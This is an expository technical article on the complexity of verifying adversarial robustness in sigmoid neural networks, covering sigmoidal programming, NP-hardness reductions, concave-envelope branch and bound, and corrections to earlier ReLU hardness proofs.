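# The computational hardness of verifying robustness in neural networks with sigmoid activations

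## What it means to verify a sigmoid network exactly

Neural network verification means trying to prove that a trained network behaves as intended on every input in some set, not just the inputs that have been tested. The most studied property is robustness. An image classifier with excellent test accuracy will often change its answer after a change to the picture that no human would notice. Such an altered picture is called an adversarial example. A robustness guarantee establishes that no alteration below a stated size will change the network's answer for a given picture. Complexity theory studies how much computation such a guarantee requires, which depends on the function each neuron computes. Much of the theory concerns the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which computes max(0, t) and so consists of two straight pieces. The sigmoid unit is curved, so proofs about straight pieces do not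 automatically apply to it.

### The network, the ball and the violation function

A feedforward network sends a vector of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies an activation function to every coordinate of the result. In a sigmoid network the hidden layers use the logistic function

σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)),

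which climbs from 0 to 1, passes through ½ at t = 0, and bends upward to the left of that point and downward to the right. The hyperbolic tangent is the same curve on another scale: tanh(t) = 2σ(2t) − 1. One can therefore turn a tanh network into a sigmoid network by doubling some weights and shifting some biases, and a hardness result for either kind holds for the other. The last layer is linear and produces one score for each label, and the network's decision is the label with the highest score. Many classifiers put a softmax on top, which turns the scores into probabilities, but this leaves their order alone and a verifier can ignore it.

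All weights and biases are rational numbers, because complexity theory measures the resources a computation uses against the length of its input in bits, and an arbitrary real number cannot be written in finitely many bits. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) writes each weight as a fraction in binary and defines the size of the network as the total length of these fractions. The restriction to rational numbers does not matter in practice, since the floating-point numbers in a trained network are already fractions. A ReLU network with rational weights maps rational inputs to rational outputs, but σ(t) is irrational at every rational t except 0. Even determining which of two labels a sigmoid network scores higher at one given input therefore requires comparing expressions built from irrational numbers.

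For a reference input x̄ that the network labels i and a radius ε, the inputs within distance ε of x̄ form a ball whose shape depends on how distance is measured. Under the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single coordinate, the ball is a box: every coordinate may move by up to ε independently. Under the ℓ2 (Euclidean) distance, it is round. The box is convenient because a short list of linear inequalities describes it. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, point out that robustness then fits the standard verification file format, which consists of a region of allowed inputs, a region of wrong outputs, and the question of whether any allowed input produces an output in the wrong region.

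Take a rival label j and let f(x) be the score of j minus the score of i. This is the violation function: it is positive exactly where j beats i. A tie counts here as keeping the label, the convention of Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*. (Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives a tie to the label with the smaller index, which makes a difference only when the largest value of f is exactly 0.) Since f is continuous and the ball is closed and bounded, f has a largest value there. If that value is positive, the point where f reaches it is an adversarial example. If it is zero or less, no input in the ball lets j win. So

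no input in the ball changes the label from i to j ⇔ the maximum of f over the ball is at most 0.

With K labels there are K − 1 such maximizations, one for each rival.

For a linear classifier the maximization takes one line. There f(x) = v·x + d, and the largest value over the ℓ2 ball is f(x̄) + ε‖v‖₂, as Dvijotham and colleagues recall; over the box it is f(x̄) plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of v. With one hidden layer of sigmoid units the violation function becomes

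f(x) = Σₕ cₕ σ(wₕ·x + bₕ) + d,

where wₕ and bₕ are the weights and bias of hidden unit h, and cₕ is the weight from that unit to output j minus its weight to output i. Every term is an S-shaped curve in one variable, right way up or upside down, and maximizing such a sum over a convex set is a sigmoidal program, a problem that has a literature of its own. No formula for the maximum is available any more, and f can have many separate peaks.

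### Why a failed attack proves nothing

One input and two hidden units are enough to show the difficulty. Let label A have the constant score 0.98 and label B the score σ(6x − 3) + 1.05·σ(−6x − 3), with reference input 0 and ε = 1. The violation function is

f(x) = σ(6x − 3) + 1.05·σ(−6x − 3) − 0.98 on the interval [−1, 1].

At the reference input, f is about −0.88, so the network chooses label A by a wide margin. One hidden unit switches on towards the right end of the interval and the other towards the left end, and both are almost off near the middle. As a result, f is lowest just to the right of 0 and rises towards both ends. A search that starts at x = 0.5 and keeps moving uphill reaches the edge of the ball at x = 1, where f is about −0.03. It stops there because every nearby input in the ball gives a lower value, and it reports no adversarial example. Yet at x = −1, f is about +0.02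 and the label changes. The label changes only for inputs between −1 and about −0.94, some 3 per cent of the interval.

In one dimension, a second search from the left fixes the mistake. With n inputs, a box has 2ⁿ corners, so trying them all quickly becomes infeasible as n grows. The difficulty comes from hidden units that share inputs, because a change that raises one term can lower another. If each hidden unit depended on only one input, f would be a sum of one-variable functions over the box, and one could maximize each separately, however many inputs there were.

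Practitioners have made this mistake with real sigmoid networks. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, proposed protecting networks by training them into saturation, where the units' outputs are close to 0 or 1. Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, trained a small saturated sigmoid network. It classified 97.2% of clean images correctly, and 96.6% after a standard attack that takes one step along the sign of the gradient. But the slope of σ far from 0 is so small that it was rounded to zero. For 97.9% of the images the entire gradient was exactly zero, and the attack returned the image unchanged. Brendel and Bethge then made the sigmoids less steep, for the gradient computation only, and applied the resulting perturbations to the original network.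 Accuracy fell to 1.7%, so the high score under the first attack was no evidence of robustness. They did not have the code for the earlier work and left open whether its networks would fail in the same way.

This error continued after 2017. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test for attacks. The test retrains only a network's last layer, to separate points inside the ε-ball from points on its boundary, which guarantees that adversarial examples exist. An attack that finds none in the altered network is too weak to be evidence that the original is robust. For eleven of thirteen published defenses, the attack used in the defense's own paper failed this test.

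An attack evaluates f at some points and returns the largest value it finds, which is a lower bound on the maximum. If this bound is positive, the maximum must be positive too, but if it is negative, the maximum could still have either sign.

### Decision problems and the direction of a reduction

Complexity theory mostly studies decision problems, which are families of yes-or-no questions. Here the problem is to decide whether, given a network, a reference input, a radius and a rival label, the ball contains an input x with f(x) > 0. Asking for yes or no instead of the maximum of f loses little, because subtracting a constant t from the output bias changes the question to whether the maximum is above t. If t is the midpoint of the range in which the maximum can lie, each answer halves that range.

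A problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. It is in NP if every yes answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The standard example is 3SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to variables makes every clause in a list true, where each clause is an "or" of three variables or negated variables. A satisfying assignment is the certificate. A problem is in coNP if every no answer has such a certificate. Almost all specialists believe that NP is larger than P and differs from coNP, but nobody has proved either.

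Deciding whether a violation exists is the NP-type question, because an adversarial example proves a yes answer and can be checked, at least up to rounding, by running the network on it. Certifying robustness is the complementary problem, so its natural class is coNP. An algorithm for either problem solves the other by reversing its answer, which is why the literature loosely calls both NP-hard. A proof of robustness, however, must cover infinitely many inputs. Wurm and Bollig classify certification for ReLU networks as coNP-complete, so if every robust ReLU network had a short, checkable proof of its robustness, NP would equal coNP.

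A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, which is called a reduction. In practice, a proof of NP-hardness reduces a single problem already known to be NP-hard, such as 3SAT, to the new one. Wurm's reduction from 3SAT builds a ReLU network with one input z for each variable. The signal for "the variable is true" is 2(z − ½) clipped to [0, 1], and the signal for "false" is 2(½ − z) clipped the same way, so at most one of them is positive. For each clause, the network adds the clause's three signals and caps the sum at 1, and the output M is the total over all m clauses. When every input is 0 or 1, M is the number of satisfied clauses. Rounding any other inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers M. The largest value of M is therefore m if the formula is satisfiable and at most m − 1 if it is not.

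This becomes a robustness question if the reference input is (½, …, ½), ε = ½ in the ℓ∞ distance, and f = M − m + ½. At the reference input, every signal is zero and f is negative. The function f is positive somewhere in the box exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so a fast verifier for ReLU networks would also solve 3SAT quickly. Sälzer and Lange (2021) show in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that a single layer is enough for hardness when the question is whether some valid input produces a valid output.

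Translating 3SAT into verification shows that verification is hard, but translating verification into a hard problem shows only that a solver for that problem could also do verification. Easy problems can be translated into hard ones too. For example, verifying a linear classifier is a sigmoidal program, because the definition of a sigmoidal function admits any convex or concave function, including a straight line. Sigmoidal programs are NP-hard in general, yet a linear classifier can still be verified with a one-line formula. Proving a special case hard requires showing that the hard instances occur within it.

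Hardness results also need caution when carried from one activation function to another. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) infers that smooth activations are at least as hard as ReLU because they introduce transcendental constraints. Proving this would require a reduction, and the presence of exponentials does not provide one. Wurm's construction depends on signals that are exactly 0 over a range of inputs, but σ is not constant on any interval, so a proof for sigmoid units needs a different construction or a careful estimate of the error.

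NP-hard and NP-complete are also different claims. An NP-complete problem is NP-hard and also in NP, which puts an upper bound on its difficulty. ReLU verification is in NP because, as Wurm describes, a certificate can guess which linear piece each unit is on, and a linear program can finish the check. Sigmoid units have no linear pieces, so the obvious certificate is the violating input itself. Checking it means determining the sign of an expression full of irrational numbers, whose value may be very close to zero. Bournez and colleagues write that exact verification with smooth activations "quickly leaves classical complexity classes". *Verisig* (2018) shows that it is decidable for one hidden layer, and for deeper networks if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true. For exact verification of sigmoid networks, the claim to look for is therefore NP-hardness,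 and NP-completeness would also require showing that the problem is in NP.

### Exact answers, tolerances and bounds

A verifier is sound if every network it certifies is robust. It is complete if it also certifies every robust network and finds a violation in every network that is not robust. Exact verification requires both properties, with no numerical tolerance.

Verification with tolerance accepts either answer near the borderline. Bournez and colleagues use a version with two thresholds, which they confusingly call robust verification. In terms of f, and ignoring a fixed factor between f and the distance they measure in output space, the verifier must report a violation if the maximum of f is at least −δ, and must report none if it is below −2δ. Between these thresholds, either answer is allowed. This version is cautious, since it rejects some networks that are robust by a small margin,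 but the verifier needs to compute f only to a stated accuracy.

Other methods compute only an upper bound on the maximum of f. If the bound is at most 0, the network is robust, but a positive bound is inconclusive. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, encloses the sigmoid curve in rectangles. For t between 0 and 1, for example, he allows the output to be any number from 0.5 to 0.73. The rectangles contain the whole curve, so a proof about them holds for the network. They also contain points off the curve, so an apparent violation may occur only at those points. This method is therefore sound but incomplete, as is the one that Dvijotham and colleagues build from a different relaxation.

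The one-input example shows how much the three can differ. Suppose the constant score of label A varies, and take δ = 0.001. The crudest upper bound takes each sigmoid at its maximum over the interval, as though both maxima could occur at the same x.

| Score of label A | Maximum of f | Exact answer | Answer with tolerance | Crude upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.020 | violation | violation | 0.973, no conclusion |
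| 1.0004 | −0.00007 | robust | violation | 0.952, no conclusion |
| 1.1 | −0.100 | robust | robust | 0.853, no conclusion |
| 2 | −1.000 | robust | robust | −0.047, robust |

At a score of 1.1 the network is robust by a clear margin, but the crude bound fails to show this because it allows both units to be on at once, which no single x can do. Cutting the interval at 0 and bounding each half separately gives about −0.05 on the left and −0.10 on the right, which proves robustness. A verifier can keep cutting until the bounds are tight enough, a method called branch and bound that many complete verifiers use. With n inputs, cutting each input's range just once already makes 2ⁿ boxes.

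## Sigmoidal programming and its hardness before neural network verification

### Budgets and S-shaped returns

Operations researchers were maximizing sums of S-shaped functions by 1970, long before work on neural network verification. They usually studied how to divide a fixed budget, such as a firm's advertising budget for several markets. A little advertising in one market achieves almost nothing, a larger campaign brings a good return, and spending beyond that adds little. The return from each market is therefore an S-shaped function of the money spent there, and the firm wants to divide its budget to maximize the total return.

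If every return curve were concave, with diminishing returns from the first dollar, the firm could find the best division by repeatedly moving money from markets where the last dollar earns less to markets where it earns more. This rule fails for S-curves. Srivastava and Bullo (2011), in *Hybrid Combinatorial Optimization*, consider a human operator who watches several camera feeds and whose chance of deciding correctly about each feed is an S-shaped function of the time spent on it. Suppose the operator has 15 hours for three identical tasks, and t hours on a task give a success chance of σ(t − 5). An even split gives each task 5 hours and yields an expected 1.5 successes. The last minute is worth the same on every task, so the rule leaves this split unchanged. But spending 7.5 hours on each of two tasks and none on the third yields about 1.85.

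Srivastava and Bullo explain this by maximizing f(t) − ct for a single task, where c is a penalty per hour. With f(t) = σ(t − 5), it is best to spend at least 6.8 hours if c is below about 0.125 and no time if c is higher, so 3 hours is never the best choice. Although time is continuous, the operator therefore faces a yes-or-no choice about each task, and such choices are the usual source of NP-hardness.

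The extreme case is a step function, which returns nothing until an item has received its full weight and then returns its full value. The allocation problem is then the NP-hard knapsack problem of choosing items with given values and weights to get the most value within a budget. Ağralı and Geunes (2009), in *Solving knapsack problems with S-curve return functions*, showed that the problem with S-curves is also NP-hard. For budgets that come in whole units, they gave an algorithm that runs in pseudo-polynomial time, meaning time polynomial in the numbers' values rather than in their number of digits. They also discuss an approximation scheme for this version, which gets within any chosen percentage of the optimum in time polynomial in the input length and the inverse of that percentage. Srivastava and Bullo give a fast algorithm for continuous budgets that guarantees at least half the optimal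 return, and the journal paper *Knapsack problems with sigmoid utilities* adds an algorithm for assigning items among several budgets. The knapsack problem with S-curves, which has only one constraint linking its variables, is therefore hard to solve exactly but fairly easy to solve approximately.

### The definition of a sigmoidal program

Madeleine Udell and Stephen Boyd, then at Stanford University, gave the general problem its name. Udell and Boyd (2013), in *Sigmoidal Programming*, a talk, define it as

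maximize f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ) subject to x ∈ C,

where C is a convex set and each fᵢ is a sigmoidal function of its own variable. A continuous function on an interval is sigmoidal in their sense if it is convex, or concave, or convex up to some point z and concave after it. Udell and Boyd (2014), in *Maximizing a Sum of Sigmoids*, a draft paper, use the same definition and require C to be closed, bounded and nonempty.

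Some problems that don't appear to fit the definition can be rewritten so that they do. An upside-down logistic curve is concave first and convex afterwards, but since −σ(t) = σ(−t) − 1, reversing the variable and subtracting a constant gives the required convex-then-concave form. A function with several known inflection points can be split into sigmoidal pieces, with a constraint that keeps their arguments equal. Each fᵢ takes only one variable, but linear constraints can make that variable a combination of others. In one of the draft's applications, a politician chooses positions y on several issues, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The expected number of votes from state i is an S-shaped function fᵢ of the combination xᵢ = wᵢ·y. The total to be maximized, Σ fᵢ(wᵢ·y) over a box, has the same form as the violation function of a network with one hidden layer.

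The definition also admits any convex function, and the proof of hardness depends on this.

### The proof of NP-hardness

The proof starts from 0/1 integer linear feasibility: given a matrix A and a vector b, is there a vector x with every entry 0 or 1 and Ax = b? This is one of the problems that Richard Karp proved NP-hard in 1972. Udell and Boyd translate it into the sigmoidal program

maximize Σ xᵢ(xᵢ − 1) subject to Ax = b and 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 for every i.

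The reduction keeps A and b unchanged, lets each variable take any value between 0 and 1, and maximizes the sum of the terms xᵢ(xᵢ − 1). Each term is 0 when xᵢ is 0 or 1 and negative in between, so the sum is at most 0 and equals 0 only if every xᵢ is 0 or 1. So the maximum is 0 exactly when Ax = b has a 0/1 solution. (If Ax = b has no solution with every variable between 0 and 1, the set C is empty and the answer is no; a linear program detects this in polynomial time.) Sigmoidal programming is therefore NP-hard.

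Two small equations show both outcomes. For

2x₁ + 3x₂ + 4x₃ = 5

the point (1, 1, 0) satisfies the equation, and the optimum is 0. Now change one coefficient:

2x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃ = 5.

The left side is even for every choice of zeros and ones, so it is never 5. A convex function on a region with flat sides takes its largest value at a corner, and at each corner of this region two variables are 0 or 1 while the equation fixes the third. The objective is −¼ · ¾ = −3/16 at the corners (1, 1, ¼), (1, 0, ¾) and (0, 1, ¾), and −¼ at (½, 0, 1) and (0, ½, 1). The maximum is −3/16, which is below 0, so the answer is no.

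The gap between the optimal values of yes and no instances can be far smaller than 3/16. The equation ax₁ = 1, for a whole number a above 1, has no 0/1 solution, and the optimum of its sigmoidal program is −(a − 1)/a². If a has a hundred binary digits, this differs from 0, the optimum for a yes instance, by less than 10⁻²⁹. The proof is about exact optimization, and a solver with a fixed numerical tolerance would mistake some no instances for yes instances.

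The construction uses the function x(x − 1), a convex quadratic that is not S-shaped. In her 2017 lecture notes *Branch and Bound Methods*, Udell states the reduction more generally, for any sigmoidal g on [0, 1] that is zero only at 0 and 1. This condition is slightly too loose because it admits x(1 − x), which is concave and therefore sigmoidal, but rewards fractions where the proof needs to penalize them. The function g must also be negative between 0 and 1. The logistic function satisfies neither condition, since it is strictly increasing and so cannot have the same value at 0 and at 1.

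The second ingredient is the system of equations Ax = b, which can be any linear equations. All the difficulty comes from these equations, since x = 0 is optimal without them. The proof therefore shows that the class of sigmoidal programs contains hard problems, specifically convex quadratics under arbitrary linear equations. The proof uses no logistic functions, and it leaves open whether a narrower class, such as sums of logistic functions of linear combinations over a box, also contains hard problems.

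### Is the optimum hard to approximate?

Several sources make the stronger claim that sigmoidal programming is NP-hard even to approximate. The 2013 talk adds in parentheses that sigmoidal programs are "Also NP-hard to approximate, using reduction from MAXCUT", and Udell's 2017 lecture notes repeat the remark word for word. An undated web abstract of *Maximizing a Sum of Sigmoids* describes the general problem as "NP-hard to approximate", while the abstract of the 2014 draft describes it only as "NP-hard". None of these documents contains the reduction. The draft's section on complexity gives the proof above and then discusses cases in which approximation is easy. Udell and Boyd (2014), in *Bounding Duality Gap for Separable Problems with Linear Constraints*, cite their earlier work for the stronger claim and do not prove it either.

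The claim is nonetheless true, and a reduction from MAXCUT proves it in a few lines. MAXCUT is the problem of dividing the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois list it as NP-complete and hard to approximate within a certain constant. The reduction gives each vertex v a variable xᵥ between 0 and 1, gives each edge from u to v a variable t with the constraint t = xᵤ − xᵥ, and maximizes the sum of |t| over all edges. When every xᵥ is 0 or 1, the sum counts the edges between the two groups. With the other vertex variables fixed, the sum is a convex function of xᵥ, so a fractional xᵥ can be moved to 0 or 1 without lowering the sum. Repeating this for each vertex turns any feasible point into a division with at least as many edges between the groups as the point's value. The two problems therefore have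 the same optimum, and an algorithm that always came close to the optimum of a sigmoidal program would come equally close for MAXCUT.

This reduction has the same limits as the first one. The absolute value is convex and V-shaped, and the program needs one linear equation for every edge. The reduction shows that the class as Udell and Boyd define it is NP-hard to approximate, but it doesn't show this for logistic functions in particular.

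### The concave envelope

Udell and Boyd's algorithm for solving sigmoidal programs relies on an easily computed upper bound on the optimum. To get this bound, the algorithm replaces each fᵢ with a concave function that lies on or above it, then maximizes the sum of the replacements. Maximizing a sum of concave functions over a convex set is a convex optimization problem, for which fast methods exist. The tightest possible replacement is the concave envelope, the smallest concave function on or above fᵢ on the interval in question.

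The concave envelope of an S-curve on an interval from l to u is simple to find, although finding the envelope of an arbitrary function can be difficult. It follows a straight line from the left end of the curve, (l, f(l)), to the point w where the line just touches the curve from above, and then follows the curve itself from w to u. Bisection finds w quickly. If a trial point x is too far left, the line from the left end through (x, f(x)) crosses the curve at x from above to below, and if x is too far right, it crosses from below to above. If the line would touch the curve only beyond u, the envelope is the straight line from one end of the curve to the other.

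Take f(x) = σ(x − 2) on the interval from −5 to 5. The line touches the curve at w ≈ 4.09 and has a slope of about 0.098. The distance between the envelope and the curve is greatest near x = −0.09, where it is 0.371. Udell and Boyd call this greatest distance the nonconvexity of the function, ρ(f), which is 0 for a concave function. The name fits minimization problems, where the envelope lies below the function and ρ measures how far the function is from convex.

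The operator's minimum of 6.8 hours is a tangent point of this kind, where the line from the left end touches σ(t − 5). The slope of that line is the price at which the best choice jumps to zero. For allocations between 0 and w, the envelope lies above the curve.

### Branch and bound

Udell and Boyd use this upper bound in a branch-and-bound method. For each box, the algorithm computes the envelopes and solves the concave problem. The optimal value is an upper bound for the box, and because the solution is feasible, evaluating the original functions there gives a lower bound. The algorithm then picks the box with the highest upper bound and finds the variable for which the envelope and the curve are furthest apart at the solution. It splits the box at the solution's value for that variable, so the new envelope on each half touches the curve at the cut. The algorithm discards any box whose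 upper bound is below the best value found so far, since that box cannot contain the optimum. It stops when the highest upper bound and the best value agree to within the chosen tolerance.

An example from the 2013 talk models two groups of voters with opposite wishes by maximizing σ(x₁ − 2) + σ(x₂ − 2) subject to x₁ + x₂ = 0. If both variables range from −5 to 5, the first concave problem gives an upper bound of 0.980. Every point from x₁ = −4.09 to x₁ = 4.09 attains this bound, because both envelopes are straight there and have the same slope. The solver may return the midpoint, x₁ = x₂ = 0, where the true value is only 0.238.

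The algorithm cuts x₁ at 0. On the half with x₁ ≤ 0, the concave problem has its optimum at (−5, 5), where both envelopes touch their curves, so the upper and lower bounds coincide at 0.953 and this half needs no further splitting. On the other half, the upper bound is 0.980, at (4.09, −4.09), where the true value is 0.892. All the error is in x₂, so the algorithm cuts x₂ at −4.09. One piece gives 0.953 again, at (5, −5). The other has an upper bound of 0.893, which is below 0.953, so the algorithm discards it. Solving these five concave problems proves that the maximum is 0.953 and that the politician should side entirely with one group.

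When all the constraints are linear, one can replace each envelope with a few tangent lines and solve linear programs instead, as Udell and Boyd do in their experiments. They describe their work as the first to use branch and bound with convex subproblems to solve sigmoidal programs globally. However, Srivastava and Bullo report that Ağralı and Geunes had already combined concave envelopes with branch and bound for problems with a single budget constraint. Udell and Boyd extend the approach to general convex constraint sets. An earlier method for network traffic approximated the problem with polynomials, but it required so much computation that its largest example had 9 variables and 7 constraints.

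The draft proves that the algorithm always ends and bounds the number of boxes. For a total error of at most ε, cutting can produce at most

∏ᵢ ( ⌊ (hᵢ(zᵢ) − hᵢ(lᵢ)) (zᵢ − lᵢ) / (ε/n) ⌋ + 1 )

boxes, where zᵢ is the inflection point of fᵢ, lᵢ is the left end of its interval and hᵢ is the slope of fᵢ. Each factor counts how many slices the convex part of one curve may need, and the factors multiply because slices in one variable combine with slices in every other. For the curve σ(x − 2) on [−5, 5] and an error of 0.01 per variable, the factor is 175. With ten such variables the product is about 2.7 × 10²². This is only an upper limit on the work. The draft gives no family of problems on which the algorithm really takes exponential time, but since the class is NP-hard, no method can be fast on all of it unless P equals NP.

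### Why few constraints help

The number of variables turns out to matter much less than the number of constraints that tie them together. Suppose all the constraints are linear, and count only those that involve at least two variables, since a limit on a single variable just shortens its interval. Let m be this number. In *Bounding Duality Gap*, Udell and Boyd prove that the concave problem has a solution whose true value falls short of the upper bound by at most

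ρ[1] + ρ[2] + … + ρ[min(m, n)],

where ρ[1] ≥ ρ[2] ≥ … are the nonconvexities of the n functions in decreasing order. With one budget constraint, the error is at most that of the single worst curve, whether there are ten curves or ten thousand.

At a solution of the concave problem, a variable causes an error only if it lies strictly inside a straight part of its envelope, where the envelope is above the curve. If more than m variables cause errors, the m linear constraints leave at least one line along which those variables can shift slightly in both directions without breaking any constraint. The envelopes are straight there, so the total changes at a constant rate along this line. The solution is optimal, so the total cannot rise in either direction and must stay the same. The solution is then the midpoint of a segment of equally good solutions. A corner of the optimal set is not the midpoint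 of any such segment, so a solution there has at most m variables with an error, and each error is at most that variable's ρ.

The bound is guaranteed only at corners of the optimal set. In the problem of the two groups of voters, m = 1 and the bound is 0.371. The corners, x₁ = 4.09 and x₁ = −4.09, fall short of the upper bound by 0.088. The midpoint falls short by 0.741, about twice what the bound allows, because both variables have an error there. Udell and Boyd give a more extreme example, equivalent to n prizes that each pay 1 if one spends a full unit on them and nothing otherwise. With a budget just under n, spreading the money evenly is optimal for the concave problem but wins nothing, while a corner solution wins n − 1 prizes. The 2014 draft omits the corner condition and applies the bound to whatever solution the solver returns. *Bounding Duality Gap* finds a corner with probability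 one by minimizing a random linear function over the set of optimal solutions.

Related bounds, both older and newer, rest on the Shapley–Folkman theorem, according to which a sum of many sets is close to convex even if the sets are not. Ivar Ekeland and Jean-Pierre Aubin used it in 1976 to bound the error by min(m + 1, n) times the largest nonconvexity. Udell and Boyd's bound is smaller and cannot be improved in general, because with the prizes and a budget just under 1, the true optimum is 0, the upper bound is almost 1, and ρ[1] = 1. *Refined Shapley-Folkman Lemma and Its Application in Duality Gap Estimation* (2016) sharpens the measure of nonconvexity by limiting how many points of each function an average may combine. *Two-stage stochastic algorithm for solving large-scale (non)-convex separable optimization problems* (2026) uses such a bound for problems with many agents and few shared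 constraints, and points out that the theorem alone does not construct a solution that meets the bound.

Having few constraints makes a good approximation easy to find, but an exact answer can still be hard to compute, so the theorem does not conflict with the hardness of the knapsack problem. Asking whether 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃ = 5 has a 0/1 solution also involves just one constraint, and the general form of this question, the subset sum problem, is NP-complete. The concave envelope of x(x − 1) on [0, 1] is the constant 0, and ρ = ¼. The concave problem therefore gives an upper bound of 0 both for this equation and for 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 4x₃ = 5, and the theorem guarantees a point with a value between −¼ and 0 in each case. But the optimum is −3/16 for the first equation and 0 for the second, and distinguishing them requires further subdividing the domain.

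The guarantee also weakens as the number of constraints m grows. The politician's problem has an equation xᵢ = wᵢ·y for every state, so m is at least the number of S-curves, and the bound sums the nonconvexity of all of them.

### The experiments

Udell and Boyd's main test is a bidding problem. A bidder with a limited budget bids on n goods, values good i at vᵢ, and wins it with a probability that rises along a logistic curve with the bid bᵢ. The expected profit from good i is (vᵢ − bᵢ) times the probability of winning, which is also sigmoidal in bᵢ. In the draft, the values are random numbers between 0 and 4, and the budget is a fifth of their sum. Each row below is an average over five random problems, solved on a desktop computer to within 0.01n of the optimum.

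| Variables | Permitted error | Time in seconds | Subproblems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 7.6 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 9.0 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 1.18 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 1 | 2.39 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 2 | 26.89 | 2.0 |
| 300 | 3 | 92.08 | 2.0 |
| 400 | 4 | 211.46 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 5 | 406.85 | 2.0 |

The count falls to two because the first subproblem finds a solution and the second confirms it. The time still grows because each linear program gets larger. The error bound explains most of this pattern. With one budget constraint, the error of a corner solution is at most the largest single nonconvexity, which for these profit curves is about 1.33 regardless of the number of goods, n. The permitted error is 0.01n, which passes 1.33 at 134 goods. From that point, the theorem guarantees that a corner solution of the first concave problem is within the permitted error. A stricter test in the draft,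 with 36 goods and a total permitted error of 0.01, took 17 subproblems.

The 2013 talk reports another bidding model with a much smaller permitted error, 0.00001n, for which the algorithm needed between 2 and 7 steps for 10 to 100 goods. But this problem was already almost concave. Its curves were σ(b − 1) for bids b ≥ 0, multiplied by values below 1. Such a curve starts close to its inflection point, so it has hardly any convex part, and its envelope is never more than 0.01 above it.

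A problem with many constraints is not always difficult. The draft also considers a network in which 500 flows share 500 links, with each flow using 2.5 links on average. The usefulness of a flow rises steeply from 0 to 1. The error bound is useless with 500 constraints, but after 14 iterations the solution was within 3% of the optimum. The talk and the 2017 lecture notes also show the algorithm applied to integer programs like those in the hardness proof, with |x − ½| in place of x(x − 1). These programs have up to 100 variables, and the number of equations ranges from a tenth of the number of variables to the same number. The scale of the chart for these programs runs to 2,000 subproblems, although they are no larger than the bidding problems, which took at most 7 subproblems.

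## The 2017 and 2018 arguments that verification is NP-hard

The usual citation for the hardness of neural network verification is an appendix to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which argues that the problem the paper's tool solves is NP-complete. The tool extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, to handle ReLU units. Katz and colleagues used it to prove properties of networks from a prototype collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which has 45 networks with 300 ReLU units each.

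In that problem, the user supplies linear constraints on the inputs and on the outputs, and the tool checks whether some permitted input produces a permitted output. Robustness against one rival label is the special case in which the permitted inputs fill a box and the only output constraint is that the violation function is positive.

### Writing a formula as a ReLU network

Katz and colleagues reduce 3SAT to this problem. Their network has one input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the moment, suppose the inputs can take no other values. A negated variable becomes 1 − x. A clause whose three entries have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

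y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 0 if all three entries are false and 1 if at least one is true. The ReLU unit caps the count. Without it, a clause with three true entries would contribute 3 and could make up for two false clauses elsewhere. The last output adds up the clause values, and the output constraint requires this sum to equal m, the number of clauses.

An example is the formula (X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃). If X₁ and X₃ are true and the others are false, all three clauses have the value 1, so the sum is 3, as required. If every variable is false, the first clause has the value 0, so the sum is 2.

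A network accepts any real numbers, though, and linear constraints cannot restrict an input to 0 and 1, because constraints that allow both also allow everything in between. Katz and colleagues therefore add a small piece of network for each input, which computes

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

for a very small ε, and they require its output to lie between 0 and ε. They claim that this forces x to be within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, point out that it doesn't. The expression equals ε at x = 0 and x = 1, falls to 0 at a distance ε from either end, and stays at 0 in the middle. Its value is between 0 and ε for every x from 0 to 1, so the constraint excludes nothing.

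This error breaks the reduction. If every input is ½, the entries of each clause add up to 3/2, each clause has the value 1, and the sum is m. The answer to the translated question is therefore yes for every formula, even an unsatisfiable one such as the one with all eight possible clauses on three variables.

The repair is short. Sälzer and Lange replace the faulty piece with

max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½,

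which is |x − ½| − ½, and require it to be 0. That happens only at x = 0 and x = 1, and the rest of the construction then works as intended. Katz and colleagues also repaired this part in an extended version of their paper in 2021, in a slightly different way.

A 2018 proof by Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska has a similar fault. It uses a number's sign as its truth value, so −3 and −1 both count as false. But adding 2 to each gives −1 and 1, which have different signs, so the proof cannot treat all negative numbers as equivalent if it later adds to them. Sälzer and Lange write that they doubted the proofs but had no reason to doubt the NP-completeness claim.

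### Why the ReLU problem is in NP

NP-completeness also requires a short certificate for every yes answer. Katz and colleagues propose using the input as the certificate, which can be checked by running the network on it and testing the constraints. Running the network takes polynomial time in the length of the input, but the input is a list of real numbers, and their argument does not limit how many digits those numbers need. According to Sälzer and Lange, this gap remained in the 2021 version.

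Sälzer and Lange use a different certificate, with one bit for each ReLU unit. The bit indicates whether the unit is active, meaning that it passes its argument t on unchanged, or inactive, meaning that it outputs 0. An active unit with output y satisfies

t ≥ 0 and y = t,

and an inactive one satisfies

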